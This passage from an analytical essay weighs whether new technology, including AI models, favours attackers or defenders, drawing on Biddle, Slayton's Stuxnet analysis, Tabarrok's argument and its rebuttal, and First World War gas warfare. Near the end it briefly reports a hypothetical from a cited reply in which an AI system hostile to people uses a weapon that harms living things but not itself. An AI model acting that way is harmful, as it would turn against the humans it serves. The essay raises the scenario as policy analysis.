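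In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. German attackers broke through British lines in March 1918, even though machine guns and artillery supposedly favoured defence. In July 1944 British forces attacked in Normandy with air superiority and far more tanks than the Germans, yet well-prepared German defenders stopped them. In Biddle's account, technology is mainly effective against armies that don't know how to spread out, take cover and coordinate their units.

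Convoys fit Biddle's argument well, since the same ships became much safer once they sailed together. Interceptors fit it less well, because technology can set limits that skill can't overcome. No tactic would have let Safeguard's 100 interceptors stop 1,000 warheads.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) compares the value each side gets from a cyber operation, minus its cost. She says this comparison makes sense only for particular opponents with particular goals. She attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management.

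Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme and that she attributes to the United States and Israel. The attackers had to break into computers and also learn how Iranian engineers ran the machines. Much of that knowledge was not on any computer, so gathering it required expensive and risky spying. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

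That estimate does not show that defence won. Slayton also says that both governments valued the outcome far more than they spent, so a costly attack could still seem worthwhile. Stuxnet is also unusual because it required an understanding of a nuclear plant, which a criminal doesn't need to copy a customer database. An AI model that made the copying cheaper would change that criminal's costs much more than a saboteur's. Lohn reports that scholars lean towards the view that cyber conflict favours offence, but have not reached a consensus.

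Some of this disagreement is about measurement. The Cato Institute notes that researchers who followed Jervis became confused about how to measure the offense-defense balance and which variables mattered most. A claim about which of two specific tasks a model can do first avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require classifying the whole model as offensive or defensive.

### Does the balance rarely change?

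Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. The main evidence is that the share of the world's population killed in war has shown no clear long-term trend since 1400. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a powerful weapon expects its rivals to copy it, so it has good reason to look for protection.

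Gas warfare supports part of this argument. Britain used chlorine at Loos five months after the first attack at Ypres, but by then the German troops had masks. British reports listed seven British soldiers killed by the gas and no Germans. Fritz Haber, who led Germany's gas programme, is said to have warned that Germany should use mustard gas only if it was certain to win within a year, because the Allies would then produce their own. The Allies did so within a year.

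*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence, because strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. It adds that a temporary advantage may let an attacker conquer a country permanently, and that later improvements in defence don't help people who have already lost. Germany had a temporary advantage at Ypres but lacked the troops to exploit it.

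The death figures are also ambiguous. According to the reply, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people in the world, while several have done so in each century since. This could mean that weapons have become more destructive, or that wars now involve more countries at once. A civil war that devastates one small country barely affects the global death rate.

The argument that attackers must also defend themselves applies best to states with armies and cities of their own. A criminal with few computers to protect has less to fear from a copied exploit. The reply describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system hostile to people might use a weapon that harms living things but poses no danger to the AI.

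### How much the cases can show

Historians and policy writers tend to remember weapons that surprised people. The chlorine at Ypres is much more famous than the tear gas that soldiers failed to notice. A collection of famous cases will therefore exaggerate how often attack comes first, and it will leave out protection that was ready before an attack. For example, most European countries began supplying civilians with gas masks in the late 1930s, but the gas raids they feared never came. It is hard to know whether to count this as a successful defence, a needless precaution or neither.

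The cases here are too few and too different for an average delay to be meaningful. They also overlap, since several came from the same war, and sometimes from the same government. A fairer study would start with a complete list, such as every new weapon that several armies tested in a given period, and record what happened to each.

Analogies with a single case can be equally misleading. The Washington think tank CSBA (2012) compared cyber weapons to air power in the 1930s, because no major state had yet used either with full force against another advanced state. That is a good reason for uncertainty, but the lesson drawn from air power depends on the period examined. Someone who looked only at the history up to 1932 would conclude that the bomber always gets through, but might conclude that radar had solved the problem if the history continued to September 1940.

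These cases differ from AI mainly in that most of the weapons did not improve the means of protecting against them. Having more mustard gas didn't help anyone make protective clothing, and a better U-boat didn't help merchant ships escape. A general-purpose model that gets better at understanding code may become more useful to attackers and defenders at the same time. There were partial precedents for this. Chemical industries supplied both gas and the materials for masks, and radar later helped bombers find their targets. But no earlier countermeasure could be copied to millions of computers within hours of its invention, so the years that factories and shipyards needed are a poor guide to how quickly software could spread. The months or years that people took to approve, trust and install a countermeasure are probably a better guide.
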